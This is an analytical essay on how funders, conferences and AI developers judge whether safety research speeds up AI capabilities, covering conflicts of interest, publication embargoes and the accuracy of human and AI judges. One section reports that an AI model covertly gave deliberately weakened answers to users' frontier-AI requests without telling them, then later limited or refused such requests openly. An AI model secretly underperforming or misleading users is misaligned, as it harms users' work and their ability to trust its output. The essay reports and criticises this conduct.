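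Officers can interview outside experts as part of their grant work, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers. The page also says that Jake Mendel, one of the programme officers, was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. That experience is relevant, but Apollo doesn't train frontier models.

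The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to judge. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. Its staff may therefore have a good idea of which methods work at scale. But their knowledge of companies' secrets goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI at the start of 2023 would have missed the first convincing results from RLSlow, the project behind its reasoning models, and might have judged a similar academic proposal a year later to be a large advance. Former employees may also have promised not to reveal what they know.

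One LTFF manager, who had recently evaluated more AI safety grants than any colleague, worked at ARC Evals (now METR) and had turned down a job at Anthropic. Another manager thought private information rarely helped much in judging capability risks. That may be true of a proposal whose main aim is plainly to build stronger models, but it is much less convincing for a training method that developers may already have.

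### Funders with a stake in developers

A funder's conflict of interest is easy to miss because funders give money away. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt among the investors. Moskovitz co-founded Good Ventures, which has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money. Tallinn is a major donor to AI safety research, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, a backer of the Alignment Project.

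Their investments don't show that any grant officer has favoured Anthropic, and a donor who means to give the profits away may care more about safety than about the share price. But a large holding can make it profitable to fund work that advances capabilities. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of shares in one developer and is considering a $1 million grant. If the resulting method makes the developer 0.1% more valuable, the foundation gains $10 million, ten times what it spent. If it correctly refuses the grant because the method would advance capabilities, it gains nothing.

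Anthropic's founders may make this situation more common. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026) that each of the seven had pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that they could do so without losing their majority vote on most company matters. If foundations receive and keep those shares, their budgets will depend on Anthropic's success. Selling the shares would remove the foundations' financial stake, but their largest donors would still run a frontier developer.

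The LTFF said in 2023 that it wasn't opposed in principle to donations from employees of large AI companies, and one of its managers believed it had received little from them. Anthropic was still private then, but its staff can now become much larger donors, so a fund that wants to judge side effects should publish how much of its income comes from them.

Developers also pay for outside safety research directly. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for work on aligning systems more capable than people, half of it from Eric Schmidt. Among funders, only a developer can check whether it already has the method in a proposal and how similar methods performed at scale. But it also profits if the method makes its models more capable, and it sees outsiders' ideas before they publish them, so its decision to fund a project is poor evidence that the project won't advance capabilities.

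The Alignment Project combines several of these interests. The UK AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers. Under the fund's terms, researchers keep the intellectual property from their projects, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The terms include no commitment to give developers such a licence. For-profit applicants may receive venture capital in exchange for shares, which gives investors a reason to welcome safety methods that also improve the company's products.

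The institute's safeguards deal mainly with bias from staff who have helped with a proposal. A staff member, called a research sponsor, helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal but can't sit on the panel that assesses the final version, because by then they may have become an advocate for it. The institute also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but it didn't say whether a backer that sells AI models must stay out of decisions on methods that could improve those models.

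Open Philanthropy's call and guide contain no recusal rule at all, though an organisation may keep such rules in a separate policy.

NSF set the strictest limits on its co-funders. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch the review and read the proposals, the unsigned reviews and the later project reports, but NSF alone chose the winners. The co-funders' employees couldn't take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF could therefore use money from two funders with a link to an Anthropic investor without giving them a say in the decisions. The Alignment Project could treat its corporate backers the same way, letting them answer factual questions about what they already use but not award scores.

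## When the developer reviews its own research

A frontier developer can review its staff's papers before any outsider reads them and decide whether to publish them. The reviewers can include people who know what the company has already built. But companies disclose little about how they do these reviews. A company might withhold a method to avoid speeding up AI progress in general or to keep it from a competitor, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

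### Anthropic's three categories

In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorted the company's research into three categories:

| Category | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make models generally better at any sort of task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Find new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, Constitutional AI |
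| Alignment science | Find out whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work | Interpretability, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave |

Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. But many of the hard cases fall under alignment capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that these methods are often "economically valuable". It also noted the long debate over whether RLHF was safety research, and said that it was. Later safety methods built on RLHF, and models trained with it are more useful for alignment research. Showing that alignment work makes models more valuable may also encourage other developers to invest in safety.

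These are good reasons to think that RLHF helped safety, but they don't rule out a side effect on capabilities. The point about encouraging other developers depends on a commercial benefit. Constitutional AI, which replaces some human feedback with a model's own judgements based on written principles, is a similar case. Anthropic lists it under alignment capabilities, but elsewhere in the same document cites it as an early example of AI speeding up AI research.

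The categories sort research by its aim, but someone judging its side effects needs to know what the research does. A team that improved the reinforcement learning step of RLHF could plausibly classify its work as either capabilities or alignment capabilities, and that choice might determine whether anyone outside the developer ever read it.

A reader raised a related problem when Anthropic's staff discussed the document on a forum. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The reader argued that if much of Claude's appeal came from RLHF and similar methods, the company had already withheld the results of alignment capabilities research for fear of side effects, and might need to be more careful about publishing that research too. The reader also worried about interpretability, because an outside lab had credited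 it when designing a new architecture.

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, replied, "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish." The company weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities. It sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review, which checks whether spreading true information would do harm. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish.

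So Anthropic weighs each case individually, the approach Christiano favoured, and a reviewer who overrates a method's safety benefit can still approve it. Olah didn't say how much safety benefit would justify a given amount of acceleration, who does the review or whether commercial staff have a say in it. A commenter in *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public* said the procedure didn't seem very public, unlike parts of the policy at Conjecture, another AI company. The commenter thought OpenAI was also holding back capabilities research, but knew of no written policy there.

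### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which excerpted the story, "strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months before release. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini model look bad.

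ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company said it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

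The reported reasons were commercial, but the policy may unintentionally reduce capability side effects, which is part of a safety reviewer's job. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a Norwegian AI company predicted that the restrictions would hinder technological progress because researchers elsewhere would have less access to DeepMind's work. She was thinking of projects like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has helped biologists. But someone worried about side effects would welcome the delay if the missing papers would have helped competitors build stronger general models.

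### What a missing paper can tell an outsider

Suppose a team at a frontier developer finds a training method that makes models safer and saves 20% of compute. One internal reviewer worries that every company would build stronger systems sooner if the paper came out. Another worries that competitors would save money. Both recommend an embargo of $E$ months. If competitors would have found the method by themselves after $T$ months, the embargo delays them by

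$$\min(E, T).$$

If a developer embargoes a paper for six months and competitors are four months from the same discovery, the embargo delays them by four months, whichever reviewer recommended it. An outsider who sees only that no paper appeared can't tell which worry prevailed, or even whether there was a paper.

If DeepMind blocked comparisons in which Gemini loses to a competitor's model, it probably did so to protect its product, because such comparisons give nobody a method to copy. Its motive is harder to infer for papers about weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind held these back too, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, and ITdaily reports that it wanted to avoid seeming hostile. But a description of a model's weaknesses can also help attackers, so a safety reviewer might have blocked the same papers.

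People have had the same trouble working out why Anthropic published so little of its safety research. A forum critic noted that Anthropic's large safety team had published only about five papers in a year, and that the company had not committed to publishing its safety research. The critic suspected that it was keeping some commercially useful safety methods to itself. Others suggested more innocent explanations, such as that good research takes time and that some findings would teach people how to break a model's safeguards. One commenter had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to clear papers that were probably harmless. Another guessed that busy researchers might not bother with a slow review.

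The commenter who had heard about the staff shortage gave a 17% chance that in four years they would find it pretty obvious that Anthropic had strategically withheld alignment research to win the race. The figure was low partly because they expected the evidence to stay unclear.

A company could clear up some of this by publishing how many papers it delayed or blocked each year, and why. The figures wouldn't reveal any methods, although outsiders would have to take the stated reasons on trust. The forum critic went further and suggested sharing withheld safety methods privately with other developers. A company that did this would give up its commercial advantage, so its safety motive would be easier to believe. But if the method also saved compute, sharing it would pass those savings to the companies best able to use them.

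### Which way the company's interests push

One DeepMind source called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left because of the restrictions. A company that wants to recruit and keep good researchers therefore has a reason to release their papers, and so does one that wants a reputation for science or safety. An internal reviewer under this pressure will tend to err by clearing papers that do advance capabilities.

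Competition has the opposite effect and leads to false alarms, because a reviewer who wants to keep a method from competitors has a reason to exaggerate the danger of releasing it. The company may even believe the exaggeration, since it would prefer to think it is withholding the paper for the public's sake rather than for profit.

The company may also want to classify useful work as safety research. Under Anthropic's categories, a team that wants to publish a better training method has a reason to present it as alignment research. The label can help a company even when it publishes nothing, because the company can then count money spent on improving its product as safety spending too. A company can do this without being dishonest. Anthropic's defence of RLHF seems sincere, but a reviewer who has decided that a method is safety research may look less carefully for its side effects.

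Competition and the wish to publish don't simply cancel out, because they affect different papers. A developer has the most competitive reason to withhold a method that would save other companies a lot of money, and is freer to publish one that is worth little to them. So when a developer with strict commercial review publishes a method, that is some evidence that its own experts didn't expect competitors to gain much from it.

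The evidence is weak, though, because companies misjudge how useful their papers will be to others. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes how OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. ChatGPT's release surprised Google, which declared a "code red". One current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

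### Withheld from competitors, used at home

Withholding a paper affects only what other developers learn. The company that made the discovery can still use it to train its own models, and a gain in one frontier developer's capabilities is still a capability side effect. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its unpublished capabilities research "generates and improves on the models" that its safety researchers study and use.

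To see how much withholding a paper can achieve, let $w_i$ be developer $i$'s share of all the compute that frontier developers spend, and $s_i$ the fraction of its spending that a new method saves. The overall saving is

$$A = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

Suppose there are four developers of equal size, so each $w_i$ is 0.25. One discovers the method that saves 20%, and the other three are in some of the situations described earlier.

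| Developer (invented) | Saving if the paper comes out | Saving if the company withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered the method | 20% | 20% |
| Has no trick of its own | 20% | none |
| Has a trick that partly overlaps with the method | 8% | none |
| Already uses the method | none | none |
| **Overall saving** | **12%** | **5%** |

Withholding the paper prevents more than half of the side effect, but 5 percentage points remain, which a reviewer who wrote "not published, so no side effect" would miss. If all three competitors already used the method, withholding the paper would prevent none of it.

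The average can also understate the problem. If the company that found the method also has the most capable models, its saving may determine how soon the next, more capable system arrives. Withholding the paper might then not delay that system at all. It would increase the company's lead, which could make the world safer if the company used the extra time for caution or if its competitors were more reckless. But any developer could claim this, and the reviewer who has to decide whether it's true works for the developer.

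Anthropic's business plan makes this a practical question. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it can't. A safety method that made Claude a more reliable research assistant would serve that plan even if nobody published it.

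An internal review should therefore judge both what other developers would gain from the paper and what the company would gain from the method. Olah's reply described only how Anthropic decides on releases. A company that took its own gain seriously could use the method in a small research model but keep it out of its next flagship. That would cost the company money, so it would be much better evidence of concern about AI progress than leaving a paper unpublished.

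Competitors can also learn about methods without a paper. A product demonstration may show them that an approach works, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities for similar reasons. Researchers who leave a company because they can't publish take what they know to their next employer.

### Anthropic judges other people's research

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to stop its customers from speeding up AI progress. It had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model, and had given a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users found the restriction in Fable's 319-page system card, where Anthropic describes the model's safety. When Fable detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI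 development, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The reason given in the original wording, which Willison (2026) copied onto a blog, was "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) lists pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design as examples of the work Anthropic had in mind.

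This was a crude judgement about capability side effects, because a classifier that screens requests by subject can't assess what the finished research would do. A safety team that wants to filter dangerous material out of a model's pretraining data, for example, might need exactly the kind of pipeline that the classifier is designed to detect. Under the original design, the team could have received worse code, blamed its own idea for the poor results and abandoned it. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known that a false alarm had spoiled the experiment.

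AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The next day Anthropic told Wired and Fortune that it would make the limits visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason.

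Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained why it had hidden them. Users can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so the company needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests and produce fewer false alarms. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new version. The change therefore probably made its judgments less accurate at first, but it also let researchers notice mistakes, complain about them or turn to another model. Those benefits justify some loss of accuracy when a company competes with the researchers it is judging.

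The reasons for the limits were as mixed as the reasons for withholding papers. In the system card, Anthropic expressed concern about "accelerating other AI developers" who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that a spokesperson also cited national security, saying the company didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, considered the competitive motive legitimate and suspected that safety and competition both played a part. Each motive is a reason to refuse many of the same requests, so the refusals don't show which one mattered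 most.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed the reverse: the company with the top model would give others access but not use it for frontier work itself. A competitor could still use that model to catch up and then build a better one, so the proposal wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing, though it was supposed to do so by definition.

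Howard's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. The company also has an incentive to be stricter with others than with itself, because wrongly flagging a customer's request does it little harm and may hold back a competitor, while wrongly flagging its own research could deprive it of a better product.

### What only internal review can do

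Despite these conflicts, the developer is the only judge that combines technical expertise, private information and the power to stop a release. If the method that saves 20% of compute comes from a developer's own safety team, an internal reviewer can have someone test it alongside the company's current recipe, which university authors and conference reviewers can't do.

Access to large models may matter even more for evaluating safety methods than for evaluating ordinary ones. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, work only on large models, and that large models can differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. If so, outsiders without access to large models may be unable to measure a safety method's side effects on capabilities. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it also supports the company's decision to build frontier models,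 but the company's RLHF experiments on models of different sizes are evidence for it.

The reviewer can also act before a paper is published. A company can hold a draft for six months or block it permanently. It can also publish the evidence that a method makes models safer while leaving out the details others would need to reproduce the compute savings. Funders and conferences have much less control over a release. Competition also gives the company a reason to use this control, since it would rather not share a method that would greatly help other developers.

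Outsiders should give more weight to a company's verdict on its own research when that verdict goes against the company's interests. For example, the company might report that a paper from its own safety team would make its models more profitable, or give up a gain it could have kept for itself. If it withholds a valuable method and cites safety, the explanation is weak evidence, because a purely commercial company would withhold the method too.

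Reviewing papers also takes time from busy senior staff. If a company depends on a few of them to clear papers, harmless safety research may wait for months or never be published. The company could ask authors to test a model's capabilities before and after applying their method, and send senior staff only the papers that show a gain or might change how developers design or train models. Someone else could check whether a paper that only describes how a model misbehaves would help attackers.

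## How to test whether a judge is accurate

An author, grant officer or company reviewer may conclude that a paper has "no material effect on capabilities". Nobody can later check whether this was right, because it doesn't specify what would count as an effect, how likely the judge thought one was or when to look for it. To build a track record, a judge has to write down a prediction that could turn out false, give it a probability and set a date for someone else to check it.

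Even thoughtful self-assessments rarely do this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. When the team announced it on a forum, a reader objected that it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could then use to improve its models. A team member replied that they expected safety researchers to use the work much more than capabilities researchers, and that the effect on capabilities researchers would be marginal if they would have discovered such methods anyway.

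Both claims are plausible, but no later event would clearly refute either. The team could instead have written a forecast that anyone with a search engine could check, such as "There is a 20% chance that by 28 August 2027, at least three papers aimed at greater capabilities will have used our procedure for collecting researchers' opinions." (The numbers are only an illustration.)

### Scoring three predictions

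The Brier score, which has been used to measure how badly authors forecast their own papers' acceptance, can also measure how well a judge predicts a safety paper's side effects on AI capabilities. The score for each prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A judge's overall score is the average across predictions, and lower is better.

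Suppose a reviewer makes three predictions about the invented university paper, whose safety method also saves 20% of compute:

| Prediction (invented) | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year, another team measures a saving of at least 10% on a model with over 10 billion parameters | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Within two years, a developer announces that a leading model used the method | 30% | No | 0.09 |
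| Within a year, a paper aimed at greater capabilities builds on the method | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The reviewer's average score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the last prediction, so three predictions are far too few to show whether the reviewer is a bad judge or was just unlucky.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a judge really believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

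$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A company reviewer who believes 30% but writes 10% to get a colleague's paper released makes their expected score worse by 0.04. That is a small price, so the record will only discourage such favours if somebody reads it and cares.

A low score can also be misleading when side effects are rare. If 5% of safety papers had a material one, a judge who answered "5%" every time would score 0.0475 without ever picking out a dangerous paper. It is better to compare the judge's score $B$ with the score $B_0$ of someone who knows only the overall rate:

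$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_0}.$$

The judge who always answers 5% has a skill of zero. The record should also count false clearances and false alarms separately, because the Brier score penalises them equally, while the people relying on the judge may consider one worse than the other.

None of the three predictions in the table tests what developers would have had without the paper. To test that, a judge could predict whether another team will post the same method within a month, which is too soon for anyone to have copied it and written it up. Developers could also reveal later what they already had. Pachocki's account of RLSlow came out about three years after the project's first convincing results, so a judge who predicted in 2023 what OpenAI knew would have had to wait until 2026 to be scored.

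If a judge persuades a research team to withhold its method, nobody will learn whether developers would have used it. The judge's record will therefore show papers that were wrongly cleared but hardly any that were wrongly blocked, and a judge who blocks too many papers will look more accurate than they are. Judges should also make predictions about papers that are already public, because their verdict can't change the outcome.

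### Can experts tell which idea will work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill. People and language models read descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the results of one conference paper, so they had been tested under the same conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks.

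Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment and reasoning. Five people with a relevant background judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Even when Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate person on each topic after seeing the answers, accuracy rose only to 60%.

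The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The experts agreed slightly more often than that, and their judgments were right about as often as coin tosses would be.

The language models did badly until they were trained for the task. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and the reasoning model o3 did about as well. Wen and colleagues described this as no better than guessing, which slightly understates the models' performance. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed, so a model that guessed independently each time would have scored about 25%.

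They then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The system scored 77% on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. On the experts' 45 pairs, it got 29 right (64.4%), only seven more than the experts. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +36 percentage points. The claim that the system beat experts "by a large margin" is therefore shaky, though its skill on the full set is much better established.

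Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. But its predictions leaned towards complex and specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to about 61% on pairs where features like these pointed to the wrong answer. This weakness could matter when judging a safety paper's side effects, because some of the methods that spread furthest are simple. In the exchange between Hendrycks and Christiano, one participant described RLHF as a typical case of "Don't be clever, just stack layers".

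### Can they agree on which proposal is better?

*TASTE* covers safety research specifically, but its answers come from people's opinions rather than experimental results. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, based on questions that could have motivated real proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each group of proposals, first alone and then in pairs, in which they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

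Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterward, when a researcher was strongly confident, others who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed 68% of the time. The benchmark keeps only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs.

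The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing.

The human figure isn't quite comparable with the models'. A forum reader pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models couldn't, and that human agreement was better than chance only after discussion. The team member accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

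In the recorded discussions, different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, caused 23% of the disagreements. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Judges of side effects would probably disagree for similar reasons, because they have to estimate whether a method still works in larger models and whether developers already have it. Discussion would clear up the misreadings, but perhaps none of the participants would know how the method performs at scale.

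### How many cases a test needs

If a judge is right on a fraction $a$ of $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For 60% on 92 pairs this is 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The same formula gives these margins for the other results:

| Task | Judge | Pairs | Correct | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
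| Which idea works better | Experts, by majority | 45 | 48.9% | ±15 points |
| Which idea works better | Trained GPT-4.1 | 45 | 64.4% | ±14 points |
| Which idea works better | Trained GPT-4.1 | 1,585 | 77% | ±2 points |
| Which unpublished idea beats its baseline | Trained GPT-4.1 | 33 | 63.6% | ±16 points |
| Which safety proposal experts prefer | Fable 5 | 92 | 60% | ±10 points |
| Which safety proposal experts prefer | Other researchers (estimate) | 85 | 77% | ±9 points |

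The true margins of error for *TASTE* are wider, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so one unusual proposal can affect many answers. The best of the 19 models may also owe its score partly to luck. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have reached about 60% nearly half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and longer reasoning helped similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

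To tell a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses, a test needs about 190 independent pairs. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

With 92 pairs, the same judge would pass slightly less than half the time. Recognising a much better judge, who is right 77% of the time, would take only about 25 pairs.

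A human committee that reviews 20 papers a year would need almost ten years to show that it was right 60% of the time, and its members would have changed by then. It could gather evidence faster by making several predictions about each paper, though when one prediction about a paper is wrong, the others tend to be wrong too.

### A direct test of side effects

Neither experiment included questions about capability side effects. A researcher can be good at picking promising safety proposals without knowing whether those proposals would help a developer build a stronger model. The two skills could even conflict, if enthusiasm for a method makes people overlook its other effects.

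Wen and colleagues' design would adapt well to testing these judges. An organiser could collect safety methods whose effect on general test scores is known, remove those scores from the descriptions, and pair each method that raised them with one that didn't. Judges would then say which method in each pair had raised scores and how sure they were. With 200 pairs, the organiser could compare authors, conference reviewers, grant officers and company staff on the same questions.

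The organiser should rerun the capability tests instead of trusting published ones, because authors may have left out gains that were awkward to report. Some of the pairs should include results from large models. Anthropic's early RLHF experiments would make a good question, since the training made small models worse and large ones better. A judge who knew only the rule that safety training reduces performance would get the large models wrong.

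This test would measure how well judges predict a measurable gain, but not whether they know what developers already have. Company employees might recognise methods that their employer had tried, which would give them an unfair advantage in the test. But judges should use such knowledge when they assess real papers, so the organiser could report these employees' scores with and without those methods.

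### AI models as judges

The evidence for trusting an AI model's opinion of a paper is weak, although a model could read every draft within minutes and has no career that depends on the verdict. The best result in *TASTE* is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the trained system that scored 77% at picking winners had learned from thousands of past outcomes. Training a model that way to judge side effects would first require measuring thousands of them.

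The models in *TASTE* also made systematic mistakes. Changing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure used the same setup as its overall 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. An organiser needs a test with known answers to find such errors, and can then correct them, for instance by hiding the question.

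Giving the models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models and hurt others. The models' written explanations suggest that they often looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked. A model trained on one committee's past verdicts could likewise learn which methods the committee disapproves of without learning what makes a method advance capabilities.

Authors may be able to persuade an AI judge too. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers with invented results and no experiments, and asked three other OpenAI models to review them. When the papers claimed extraordinary improvements, the reviewers accepted 67% of them at a score threshold chosen to match a real conference's 32% acceptance rate, and 82% at a slightly lower threshold. One reviewer, o3, raised integrity concerns about 38% of these papers, but still gave a third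 of those a score high enough for acceptance.

Asking the models directly to look for fabrication hardly helped. On 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%. In one setup o3 caught 98% of the fakes, but it also flagged 84% of the real papers. The models in the study are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But Jiang and colleagues gave the reviewers only the text of each paper, and a current model in that position would still have to trust the reported results of experiments it couldn't run. An author who described a capability gain as negligible, or left out the test that showed it, might mislead an AI judge in the same way.

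AI models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight open-ended AI research tasks, where the model designed experiments and interpreted the results while a fixed coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Unlike in *TASTE*, where a model had to judge a proposal without trying anything, a model in *TasteVal* could try an idea, see that it had failed and change course.

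A conference or funder could use an AI model to measure a method's side effects on capabilities instead of asking for the model's opinion. It could give the model the paper's code and have it compare general test scores before and after the method is applied, try the method on a larger model, and look for variants that raise capabilities further. Someone would still have to check that the experiments were sound. The search for stronger variants could itself advance capabilities, so the results should stay confidential.

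A model might also help estimate what would have happened without a paper. An evaluator could give it only the literature from before the paper appeared and see whether it proposes the same method. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) ran a large test of this kind, though for a different purpose. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. So a model's failure to propose a paper's method is little evidence that human researchers would have missed it too. If the model does propose the method, somebody else could probably have got it by asking a model.

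Most of the best models belong to frontier developers, which creates a conflict of interest. A university that asks Claude whether a secret draft would help Anthropic sends the draft to Anthropic's servers. The university could avoid this by running a smaller model on its own computers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models small enough for this, with 8 billion parameters, to pick the better of two ideas.

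### The Hyena case

Even when a judge makes a clear prediction, people may still disagree about whether it came true. The reader who questioned Anthropic's publication policy in 2023 gave an example. Stanford's Hazy Research lab had just published Hyena, a language model design meant to rival the Transformer. The lab wrote that the work "wouldn't have been possible without" progress in several fields, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the individual mechanisms inside a model.

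Transformers use attention, which compares every token in a text with the others, so the compute it needs grows quickly as texts get longer. Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions, which combine tokens using learned filters and need much less compute on long texts. In the lab's tests on fairly small models, Hyena matched a Transformer's quality with about 20% less training compute on passages of around 2,000 tokens, and its speed advantage grew with longer passages.

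Interpretability researchers had studied how Transformers pick up patterns from their input, for instance by finding an earlier appearance of the current word and predicting what came after it. The Hyena team took no component from this research, but they used small tests of skills like this to work out what attention does well and what a replacement would need. The tests helped them compare designs without training a full language model each time. But AI researchers had used tests of recall for years, so the team might have managed with older ones.

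Transformers still underlie the leading language models. Hyena had more success in biology, where sequences are extremely long. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built its Evo models of DNA on StripedHyena, a later design that mixes Hyena's convolutions with some attention.

In the exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks said he couldn't name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. He thought the field had not measurably affected performance and, from what he had heard, wasn't giving researchers insights that improved accuracy. He called it a reliably beneficial area of research.

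Christiano agreed that interpretability doesn't always have large side effects, but thought they were often far from zero. He thought work that really explained what models do inside was especially likely to have them. Another participant expected interpretability to help others invent better architectures, and cited H3, an earlier design by some of the researchers behind Hyena. Someone replied that safety researchers' many interesting ideas mostly don't affect progress, because the field gains more from spending money on larger models.

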